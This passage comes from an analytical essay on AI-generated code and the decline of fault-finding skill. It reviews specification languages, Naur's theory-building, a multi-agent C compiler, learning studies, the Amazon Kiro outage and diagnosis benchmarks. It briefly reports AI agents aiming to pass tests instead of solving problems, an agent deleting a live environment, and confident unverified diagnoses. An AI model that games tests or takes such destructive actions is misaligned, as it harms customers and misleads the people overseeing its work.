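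Writing the program takes H + R bits, however little of the detail matters. Describing it in English takes at least σ + Δ bits, so English can be shorter only if σ is less than H + R − Δ. With made-up values of H = 1,000, R = 200 and Δ = 400, the threshold is 800 bits. A rough prototype with σ = 300 might take as few as 700 bits in English, compared with 1,200 in code. A payroll system with σ = 900 would take at least 1,300 bits in English, so code would be shorter.

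The result compares only lengths and leaves out the time it takes to learn a programming language, which Wagner and colleagues admit could raise the threshold. It suggests that a prompt precise enough for an exacting task may be no shorter than the program, though it doesn't show that English can't be precise.

Another response is to make the specification exact. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) presents a language in which people write only specifications and a model writes the code. To ask for the largest number in a list, a programmer states that the list isn't empty, that the result is in the list, and that no number in the list is larger than the result. If the programmer forgot to say that the result must be in the list, the answer for a list of 3 and 7 could be 7, 8 or 1,000. Djinnlang rejects such a specification because the model has to prove that every valid input has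 exactly one answer. The model also has to prove that its program gives that answer. A separate program, the Dafny verifier, checks the proofs. Henniger and colleagues conclude that people would almost never need to read the code and could regenerate it at any time.

This is probably the best answer to the objections about determinism and vague prompts, but it has limits. An unambiguous specification can still be wrong. If a programmer forgets to exclude cancelled orders from a total, the verifier will confirm that the program includes them. The proofs do not cover speed, so a performance leak like the 201-query page could still occur. A bug in the verifier could also let a wrong program through. Djinnlang gains its precision by giving up English, much as Dijkstra would have expected. Its designers say the difference between a specification language and a programming language essentially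 disappears.

### Keeping the code and losing the prompt

Das notes that programmers keep their source code and treat the compiler's output as disposable, whereas with AI they usually keep the generated code and lose track of the prompts. To fix a bug, they give the existing code to the model, which changes part of it. Das compares this to storing a compiler's binary output and editing that.

Haldar thinks that for some kinds of apps the specification is already the source of truth. Djinnlang also works this way. With ordinary prompts, though, regenerating a program means making all the unstated choices again. Suppose a prompt for a list of orders doesn't say how to sort them. The first version puts the newest at the top, and the warehouse staff come to rely on that. A regenerated version might sort by customer name and pass every test. A good reason to keep the old code is that it contains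 the only record of the original sort order.

Das is right that this is not how people use compilers. This mostly helps anyone diagnosing a failure, because they can read the running program and compare it with last week's version.

### Faults that exist in only one place

When someone finds a compiler bug, the developers can fix it once for everybody. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) notes that one incorrect transformation can disrupt the work of countless users. Those users also make the bug easier to find, just as other people's reports helped Cloudflare and Martin find bugs.

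A fault in generated code may exist in a single program, and in that case nobody else will have seen it before it causes a failure there. Suppose a fault causes a failure once in a million runs. In a compiler that people run 10 million times a day, it will cause about 10 failures a day. In a program that one office runs 100 times a day, the first failure will take about 27 years on average.

However, a fault in one program does less damage than a fault in a compiler. Programs that people write by hand also have unique bugs, so in this respect AI-written code is more like ordinary application code than compiler output.

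Models also repeat mistakes. None of the 60 database statements that Kalumin and Deshpande collected without listing the rules contained a check. The same kind of mistake may therefore turn up in thousands of programs, each written a little differently. A better model would avoid it in new programs but would not repair the old ones. Someone would have to find and change each affected program, whereas developers only have to recompile after a compiler fix.

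### Naur's theory of a program

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, not the code. He called this understanding a theory. A programmer who has it can say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify how it is written, and see how a new requirement fits in.

In one of Naur's two cases, group B wanted to extend a compiler that group A had written, and received the annotated code, full documentation and personal advice. B repeatedly proposed changes that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length, and that would have ruined the design with patches. A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over without A's help, the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it useless.

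In the other case, a company sold a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring industrial production. The company's fault-finders had worked with the system since the design stage, and they relied almost entirely on what they already knew and the annotated code to diagnose faults. The programmers who ran individual installations had documentation and guidance from the company, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

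Naur called a program dead when the team that held its theory broke up, even if it still ran and gave useful results. By this definition, code that an agent wrote and nobody has read may count as dead from the start.

Haldar replies that nobody has ever held a theory of everything a program depends on. Abstraction lets people forget most of it, so the rest fits in their heads. This is true of processors and operating systems, but Naur was concerned with the program itself. Someone who has written a careful specification for an agent knows what the program is for, but may not know why it is structured the way it is.

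Naur also claimed that a theory could never be written down and nobody could recover it from documentation alone. Miller observes that even sympathetic readers such as the computer scientist Donald Knuth reject this. Naur's evidence was two cases from his own or colleagues' experience. Sayre and Goldberg's work on Best's part of the Fortran compiler suggests at least that people can recover much of a theory by studying the code.

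Trail of Bits describes a small case of missing theory. Its tool Vendetect, which looks for copied code, crashed for one user. Claude blamed a function that called itself, which can exhaust the stack in Python, and rewrote it. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output. The person who had written the function knew that its inputs kept it from calling itself more than a few times, but after several months away from the code, they found Claude's explanation plausible. The actual cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the user's Mac treated as the same name.

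Naur thought it usually better to discard a dead program and let a new team solve the problem afresh. This takes much less work with coding agents than it did in 1985. But if agents write the replacement and nobody studies it, nobody will hold its theory either.

### A C compiler by 16 agents

AI models also write the lower layers, though the analogy treats AI as a new top layer. In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler without human help on the code. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they took two weeks and just under $20,000 to produce 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

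Each agent claimed a task by creating a small text file, completed the task, merged its changes with the others', and repeated the cycle with no memory of what it had done. Carlini had the agents keep notes for later agents, and he put most of his effort into tests because an agent would otherwise solve the wrong problem.

This worked until the agents reached the Linux kernel. The test suites had hundreds of separate failures to divide up, but compiling the kernel was one large task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the script moved some of them back to GCC to narrow down the fault, much as Martin had done with mixed kernels. Different agents could then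 fix bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took further tests.

The agents therefore had a reference for correctness that people had spent decades building, but agents writing a new kind of layer would have no comparable reference.

The compiler still needed GCC for the code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Naur would have expected this from programmers who lacked a theory of the program, but Carlini attributes it to the limits of the model, which several newer ones have since replaced. Carlini, who used to test companies' products for security holes, was uneasy about programmers releasing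 software they had never personally checked.

Later projects have worked at lower levels of the stack. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* (Suiche, 2026) describes a kernel modelled on Windows and written in Rust, which booted in an emulator and passed all its self-tests. Passing its own tests is weaker evidence than a comparison with GCC, because the tests can rest on the same mistaken assumptions as the code. Henniger and colleagues had a model rewrite Djinnlang's translator from its specification, and the new translator could verify itself.

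### Source code that people can still read

Most programmers can't read most compiler output. The Shostack + Friends Blog says that the only people who can still think about machine code work on compilers, runtimes, chips or attacks. This exaggerates slightly, given what Cloudflare's and OpenAI's engineers managed. AI-written code, by contrast, is usually in Python, Rust or another language that many people know.

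Lattner, who started the LLVM project, read the Claude compiler's source code, design documents and change history. He found a competent textbook design that closely followed LLVM and GCC. Some of the mistakes suggested that the agents had aimed to pass the tests rather than find general solutions, so he doubted that the compiler would do well on programs outside the tests. Both the design and the mistakes would have been harder to recognize from machine code.

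Reading the code has limits, however. In *An LLM generated C compiler*, Jones ran a few basic tests and found that at least one of the compiler's optimisations did nothing, although the compiler contained code meant to perform it. Jones also remarked that noticing a missing optimisation takes a very different skill from writing one. Anthropic had released the source code but not the prompts, so readers could not see exactly what Carlini had asked the agents to build.

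In practice, AI-written code is more like the work of a contractor who has left than like compiler output. Someone with time and skill can read it and work out what it does, but it is less certain that anyone will, because agents can produce code much faster than people can read it.

### Access and control

Schmidt thinks developers who insist on reading every line are defending control rather than understanding, and that they can move their control up to the specification. Feng and colleagues distinguish access, which means that more people can generate code with AI, from control, which is the ability to inspect, evaluate, integrate, maintain and govern that code as dependable software. They argue that AI spreads access, while control may become concentrated among the people who own or understand the code and the systems that produce it.

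The distinction is useful, but the evidence for the prediction is thin. It comes from a single panel discussion at Oregon State University in April 2026, and most of the panelists were academics. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that students, early-career developers and policymakers had little voice in it, and they do not claim that the panel's views are representative.

Ownership is a real difference between AI models and most earlier layers. Anyone can read GCC's source code, and Go's developers could correct their compiler after Cloudflare showed them the fault. A company that rents a model cannot inspect it, and the provider may replace it with a version that behaves differently. In this respect the model resembles a cloud platform more than a compiler. Dash advises organisations to do part of the work with several cheap models that they run themselves, and to make sure they can change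 suppliers. That would give them more control over which model they use and when it changes, but they still could not read the model the way they can read a compiler.

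## What AI assistance does to people's ability to find faults

To oversee AI-written code, people have to notice mistakes and work out their causes as well as read the code. Programmers have mostly learned to do this by writing programs, watching them fail and fixing them. If AI does the writing and the fixing, beginners may never learn the skill and experienced programmers may lose it. Most of the evidence so far is about learning.

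### Learning a library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to use Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio. They had 35 minutes to write a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked.

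Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, though the paper reports 17%. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from 1 to 7 points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap. But it makes sense, because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

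Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
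| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The group without AI averaged about 65%. The people who relied on the assistant to find their faults scored lowest and took the longest. These groups are very small, though, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the stronger programmers may simply have preferred to ask about concepts.

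The participants earned a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to stop and study. In early trials on another recruitment platform, 35% of the group meant to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after clearer warnings.

Shen and Tamkin did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, though the result doesn't favour those tools. Anthropic's summary says the study can't settle whether a quiz taken minutes after the task predicts long-term skill. The engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objected that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes its users "slower and dumber", which is a broader claim than the study supports. The study used a chat assistant, which people have to ask for help. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, which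 need less input.

### Remembering one's own code

Programmers can find faults more easily when they remember how a program works. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) had first-year computer science students write three short functions in C, using either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features switched off. They analysed the results of 55 students.

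The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programming tasks and the other group 69%. But the ChatGPT group did worse on a quiz about the tasks and the students' own solutions, scoring 41% against 53% immediately afterwards and 39% against 52% two days later. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users had learned less to begin with.

For one question, the students had to recall a line of code they had submitted. Right after the session, 85% of the students without AI recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. Two days later, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall even part of a line, compared with 4% of those without AI.

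The ChatGPT group also spent less time on the tasks, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 24.1. They worked for 68% as long and remembered 77% as much, so the shorter time alone might explain the gap. Bergh and Vassar chose not to adjust for time because saving time is part of what the tool does. About half of the ChatGPT group pasted in the instructions and accepted the answer, while the rest wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. The study did not compare these two kinds of user.

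Recalling a line of code is very different from diagnosing a fault. Cloudflare's engineers explained a bug in a compiler that none of them had written, but they had to study unfamiliar code first. People who use AI may increasingly have to do the same with programs they submitted themselves.

### Students who learned more with AI

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite when students with and without AI spent the same time on a task. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of them did.

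Right after the session, the students took a test without AI. Those who had no access to AI during the session got 56.3% of the questions right, and those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later the difference was 3.9 points, which could be chance (p = 0.068). The AI group also wrote somewhat better essays that week, again without AI. They had spent a little less of the session writing and more of it reading and looking things up.

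Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, because students with AI access broke the test's rules more often. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain roughly in half. Nobody broke the rules a week later.

Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the AI users in this study as using ChatGPT to support their own work, 9% as having it do the work and 27% as doing both, based on the users' conversations with it. The students who had ChatGPT do the work submitted better essays in the first session but lost that advantage a week later.

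The students in Contractor and Reyes's later study also had a reason to learn, since correct answers and good essays earned them tickets in a cash lottery, whereas Shen and Tamkin's programmers earned the same whatever they learned. A programmer with a deadline is probably more like those programmers than the students. The students also didn't have to make anything work or find out why it had failed, so the study's gains may not extend to debugging.

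*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), an earlier experiment with beginning programmers, found no harm. Learners who had used an AI code generator could modify code by hand as well as those who had not. A week later, they did slightly better on tests without AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Giving up sooner

Finding a fault can take a lot of patience. Hector Martin spent about four weeks on the bug in Go, and many of his experiments led nowhere. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI makes people quicker to give up. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In each, a randomly assigned group worked through problems with an AI assistant, then lost it without warning. Everyone did the last three problems alone and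 could skip any of them without penalty.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, AI group | Solved alone, others | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass this test by asking it for answers. As a result, weak students stayed in the AI group but were dropped from the other. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in how often people skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance, but it reappeared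 in the reading experiment.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. These experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and people could skip problems without penalty. An engineer with a broken service has much more reason to keep going.

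Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a weaker effect. They had 124 people put six objects in order using a set of clues. In the middle part of the experiment, some could learn the position of one object in exchange for a small or a larger deduction of points. By the end, when nobody had help, people who had never been offered this help placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute than at the start. Those offered help for the larger deduction had improved by 1.66, and those offered it for the smaller deduction by 1.32.

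These differences could be chance, and all three groups were equally accurate at the end, though the cheap-help group was slower. People who spent more of their time thinking before asking for help tended to improve more. Once the researchers accounted for this, how often people asked made no clear difference. People also did better with AI than they later did on their own, so a manager who judges new programmers by the code they submit could overestimate their ability.

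In all these experiments people chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway. A trial with about a thousand high-school students, summarised in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), avoided this problem by assigning the kind of help. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group, whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions, did even better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam.

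### Skills that take years to form

Freund had worked on database performance for years when he recognised that a half-second delay was suspicious. An hour-long experiment cannot show whether AI would help or hinder someone in acquiring that kind of judgement. Fan calls this missing evidence the stock–formation gap, where stock is the skill people already have and formation is how they acquire more. The same person can draw on existing skill while acquiring more, as an experienced programmer does when learning a new library.

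Fan defines the change in a person's ability as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is what they could do without AI at the start and K₁ is what they can do without it later. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, mostly about skilled work, but can't measure ΔK because the records don't show what users could do alone. Experiments do measure it, but for a thousand people at most and usually over minutes or days. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding or improving skill formation across the population.

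A company could easily miss a decline in its engineers' ability to find faults without AI. Suppose it has ten engineers who learned to debug before AI and ten who started last year, and it counts how many faults the team fixes each week. AI raises the count for both groups. If the new engineers aren't learning to diagnose faults unaided, the count will still look healthy until the experienced ones leave.

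A few studies cover longer periods. In one that Fan cites, 120 students took a surprise test 45 days after studying a subject, and those who had used a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the rest. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used data from an online maths platform to compare problems that AI could easily solve with problems it could not. After ChatGPT came out, students retained less from the AI-solvable problems, as measured by supervised tests. In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on those problems rose by 85% relative to the others. General changes in the students or the teaching should have moved both results in the same direction, so the most likely explanation is that students used AI in the unsupervised tests.

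The evidence closest to years of programming practice comes from *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), which follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI and inferred it from signs such as more solutions that worked the first time and fewer quick debugging attempts. The paper reports that these signs went with smaller skill gains among people who seemed to use AI in place of practice, but not among those who seemed to use it alongside practice. The signs are ambiguous because a programmer who is simply improving also gets more right the first time.

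### Doctors who had become used to AI

All of this concerns people who are learning. The best-known evidence about people losing skills they already have comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, when they used AI for some patients and not for others, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

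The drop probably happened because the doctors had come to rely on the software to direct their attention. But the study was observational, and other things may have changed between the two periods. The patients were different people, and the centres performed far more colonoscopies after introducing AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The study also can't show whether the drop lasted.

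Finding an adenoma requires noticing it, whereas diagnosing a fault in a program also requires explaining it. Still, someone who has stopped looking carefully will miss the strange warnings and small delays that many diagnoses started from.

### Two disputed incidents at Amazon

People often cite reports about Amazon as an example of what goes wrong when engineers rely on AI. The Financial Times reported that AWS had a 13-hour outage in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment".

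Amazon blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Engadget adds that Kiro normally asks for permission before it acts, but the engineer involved had broader access than expected. Amazon then required a colleague to review access to live systems. It called the newspaper's report of a second AWS incident involving AI "entirely false".

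The two accounts of the December incident are mostly compatible. Kiro may have deleted the environment, and the wrong permissions may have allowed it to do so. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, though most engineers would probably hesitate before deleting a system that customers were using.

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents within a week. One kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The Financial Times saw a briefing note for a meeting about the site's outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Roytburg reports that someone removed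 the reference to AI before the meeting.

Amazon said only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's mistake spread so far. It also denied that AWS was involved, denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, and said the newspaper had corrected some of its original claims.

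Amazon's reply covers about a week of incidents, while the note referred to a trend over several months, so the reply doesn't fully answer the report. Nobody outside the company can check either version against the records. Even on Amazon's account, the March incident is relevant because the engineer did not notice that the advice was wrong. The engineer might have made the same mistake from reading the wiki directly, though an old page often has a date or other signs of its age, which an AI summary can leave out. Neither incident shows that using AI had made Amazon's engineers worse at their jobs.

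### What engineers say has changed

Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked programmers to rate 26 statements about their work, once for programming with AI and once without it. One statement was "I use a debugger to step through code line by line". They analysed answers from 48 people, 33 of them software engineers.

With AI, people reported using a debugger less, searching documentation less and talking less with colleagues about technical problems. They also reported less deep focus, less sense of control over the code and more switching between tasks. Writing and fixing code changed little on average. In several of the earlier cases, people learned about a lower layer through the activities that declined. Johnson and Cloudflare's engineers, for example, depended on tools that show what a running program is doing, and on other people's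 reports.

The differences were larger among people with at least five years of experience, possibly because they had more to compare with. Of the 14 less experienced people, 12 had programmed without AI for two years or less.

The survey was small, and its participants were volunteers who described their own habits partly from memory. Using a debugger less may also be harmless if AI finds the same faults faster. Mali and colleagues point out that even before AI, programmers used debuggers less than people expected.

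Other figures come from companies that sell related products. Roytburg reports that ActivTrak, which makes software for monitoring employees, analysed 164,000 workers and found that their focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9% after they adopted AI tools. Fan cites Anthropic's analysis of about 575,000 student conversations with its own product. The analysis classified nearly half of them as requests for an answer or finished work with minimal engagement. Both data sets are far larger than the survey, but neither includes a test of what people could do without AI.

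## How far AI systems can diagnose the failures themselves

AI models now find serious errors in lower layers that people had missed for decades. They are less reliable at explaining why a running system has just failed. If people who use AI get worse at finding faults, perhaps models can find the faults for them. It might then not matter much if nobody at a company could read a core dump, as long as a model could.

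### Old flaws in PHP

On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let a stranger run code on almost any server using the language. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP. People who write PHP don't have to manage memory because the software underneath does it for them, and both flaws were mistakes in how that software managed memory.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August, during an OpenAI-funded audit of PHP's source code. Calif's staff worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's security company Wiz reported finding the flaws independently some weeks later, using Wiz Atlas, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol.

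*AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) calls this one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI so far, and OpenAI presented it as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. But Calif, which used only generally available models and no special tools, said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. Both companies have a commercial interest in their accounts, since OpenAI sells models and Calif sells its experts' services.

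An earlier find suggests what Calif meant. In May, Calif's *MAD Bugs*, a series that pairs models with human experts, described a 21-year-old use-after-free error in PHP's `unserialize`, a function that turns stored text back into objects. So many flaws had already been found in that function that an expert would know to look there. In the same post, Calif announced it was hiring Stefan Esser, who had been "the PHP security guy" twenty years earlier.

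In *Software is breaking down at a systemic level*, Breck-McKye (2026) takes the October flaws as a sign of vulnerabilities "too complex for any human to identify". That seems too strong. In 2024 the security researcher Charles Fol found a roughly 24-year-old flaw in the GNU C library, which most Linux programs use, and showed that attackers could exploit it through PHP. People may have missed the October flaws mainly because few were looking, as with Heartbleed.

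### Finding a flaw and explaining an outage

Models have found flaws in kernels too. In May 2025 the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown use-after-free error in Linux's file-sharing code. Heelan first tried the model on a similar, known error. It found that error in 8 of 100 attempts and reported nonexistent errors in 28. Newer models are much stronger, but even those results were good enough for an audit. The source code doesn't change during an audit, any real flaw counts as a success, and a person can check reports against the code and discard the false ones.

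An engineer in the middle of an outage needs to find the cause of one particular failure. Some of the evidence may already be gone, and testing a wrong guess can mean restarting a service that customers are using. A list of five suspected flaws, one of them real, would be useful to an auditor, but the engineer could spend hours checking it, and the real flaw might be unrelated to the outage.

Microsoft's outage in November 2026 involved two kinds of diagnostic problem. A model that reviewed the Windows update in July might have detected that too many tasks could end up waiting for the same lock. Four months later, somebody had to trace a worldwide loss of email to that lock.

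The crashes at OpenAI give a better idea of what a model can contribute to a live investigation. ChatGPT and the engineers both suggested causes, but there was strong evidence against all of them. In Bronson's account, the turning point came when ChatGPT wrote the script that sorted a year of core dumps, which the engineers had tried to do by hand and found too laborious. The engineers had decided to study all the crashes together, and they later worked out how the library could lose its saved address. In this case, the model helped most with work that the engineers already knew how to do but could not do fast enough. But this is only one case, from a company that sells the model, and newer models have come out since.

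### Benchmarks for live failures

Researchers usually test AI diagnosis by breaking something in a demonstration system, so that they know the right answer. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* gives a model saved records of failures in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses saved failures, 754 in total, but the model has to choose which diagnostic command to run next. *ORCA-Bench* (Gong, Choi and colleagues) sets 1,079 tasks in an online shop made of 19 small programs called services. The model gets the shop's source code and more than 50 GB of records, and may start from a report as vague as "users are reporting site issues". Edge Delta's *RCA Bench* gives every model the same data and command line.

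| Benchmark | What earns full marks | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, ITBench-AA | Naming every true cause and nothing else | 56.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Wang and colleagues, Cloud-OpsBench | Naming the faulty component and the type of fault | 78% on one application, 68% on another |
| Gong and colleagues, ORCA-Bench | Naming every true cause | 25.3% at medium difficulty, 10% on the hardest tasks |
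| Edge Delta, RCA Bench | A correct diagnosis | 100% (GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon) |

The scores depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol gets 97% on RCA Bench but 56% on ITBench-AA. Two of the benchmarks come from companies with an interest in the result. Edge Delta sells monitoring software, and Traversal, which developed ORCA-Bench with two universities, sells a diagnosis product and argues on the same page that a general model is not enough.

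According to BestHub's *First Enterprise IT Ops Agent Benchmark Shows Claude Leads with Just 47%*, an answer on ITBench-AA scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the number of correct causes divided by the number of causes named. If one component is at fault, a model that names only that component scores 100%, and one that also names two others scores 33%. The rule is strict, but an engineer given three possible causes would have to investigate all three. Under this rule, a score of 56% does not mean that the model was wrong 44% of the time.

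The best score on this benchmark was 47% in May, so models are improving quickly. Models that took more steps did not reliably score higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took an average of 83 steps and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 and scored about 46%.

Some kinds of failure are far harder for AI systems to diagnose than others. In one of the two applications that Wang and colleagues used, GPT-5 diagnosed almost 90% of the easy and medium faults but none of the hard ones, which involved slow performance. The best of the eleven models diagnosed 29% of the hard faults. Easy faults often produce an explicit error message, but a system may slow down without recording the cause. Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

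When Gong and colleagues also removed the source code, accuracy fell by 9 to 16 percentage points for every model they tried. An AI system working for a cloud platform's customer would also lack the provider's source code, as well as its logs. It might read the available evidence faster than the customer's engineers, but it would have no more access than they do.

The method with the best overall score in such tables may not be the best for a manager's own system. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) found such mismatches in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, which examined three families of benchmarks covering 11 systems.

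### Correct guesses and confident mistakes

A model can name the right cause without having established it. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a currency service had stopped responding. Kubernetes sends requests only to copies of a program that carry the required labels. In this case it required two labels, and the running copies carried only one. To confirm this, an investigator has to check whether any copies were receiving requests, which labels Kubernetes required, and which labels the copies had. An investigator who skips the last check can still guess the right answer, and would get full credit on a benchmark that grades only the answer.

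GPT-5 diagnosed 68% of cases correctly on each of the two applications. It gave a correct diagnosis without complete evidence in 33% of all cases on one and 29% on the other, so between 40 and 50% of its correct diagnoses lacked some of the evidence needed to confirm them. Agents that repair code also reach correct results without verifying them. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study in which, depending on the model, up to 23% of the runs that passed their tests had reached the repair by a chaotic or unverified route.

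AI agents tend to misdiagnose failures in a few ways. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examined 5,000 diagnostic runs and found that agents overlooked evidence, misread it or reasoned without it. In one run, the agent reached the faulty service but did not look at its measurements, then went back and blamed the service where the symptoms had appeared. Software that checked for such errors raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, so some of these mistakes are fairly easy to prevent.

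AI systems also tend to stop investigating too soon. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) observed an agent that tended to blame the first abnormal reading it found. Epoch AI reported a similar weakness in November 2026, after trying six recent models on its own research work. The models relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Epoch AI's tasks did not involve outages, but an engineer sorting through thousands of log entries also needs to pick out the ones that matter.

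Gopal and Krishnan improved the model's diagnoses by giving it rules about which readings indicated which fault. An agent wrote the rules by comparing failed diagnoses with the correct answers. On a separate installation of the same system, the rules raised the share of fully correct diagnoses from 14% to 36%. A fixed five-step procedure for reasoning about the evidence showed no clear benefit, so the model may have needed knowledge of the system more than a better method. But the agent could write the rules only because somebody knew the true causes of the earlier failures.

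Benchmarks seldom record how confident a model sounded, so it is harder to tell how often models are confident and wrong. The closest figure is from Gong and colleagues, who found that the weakest model they tested proposed an implausible cause in about 40% of investigations. According to slides from a 2026 USENIX conference, models sounded confident whether or not they were right, but this is based on a test of much older models.

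### Claude on call

Reports from working companies are less systematic, but they involve failures that nobody staged. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes getting a message at 10 pm that about 44 tests of a new service were not running. The engineer asked Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. Previously, finding the cause would have taken the engineer about an hour.

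Alex Palcuie, who keeps Claude running at Anthropic, is more cautious. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie calls AI superhuman at reading logs but says it still confuses correlation with causation. In one example, described in a summary on daily.dev, a cache that saves Claude from repeating earlier calculations had broken, and Claude misdiagnosed the problem as a lack of capacity. The mistake is understandable, since servers that repeat work become overloaded, as they would with too many users. Microsoft's engineers also suspected a surge in traffic at first.

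Adding servers in such a case might relieve the symptoms, which would make the wrong explanation look right. Palcuie also found Claude's accounts of past incidents readable but shallow, and said the model lacked the knowledge engineers build up about a system over years.

### Whether one model can check another

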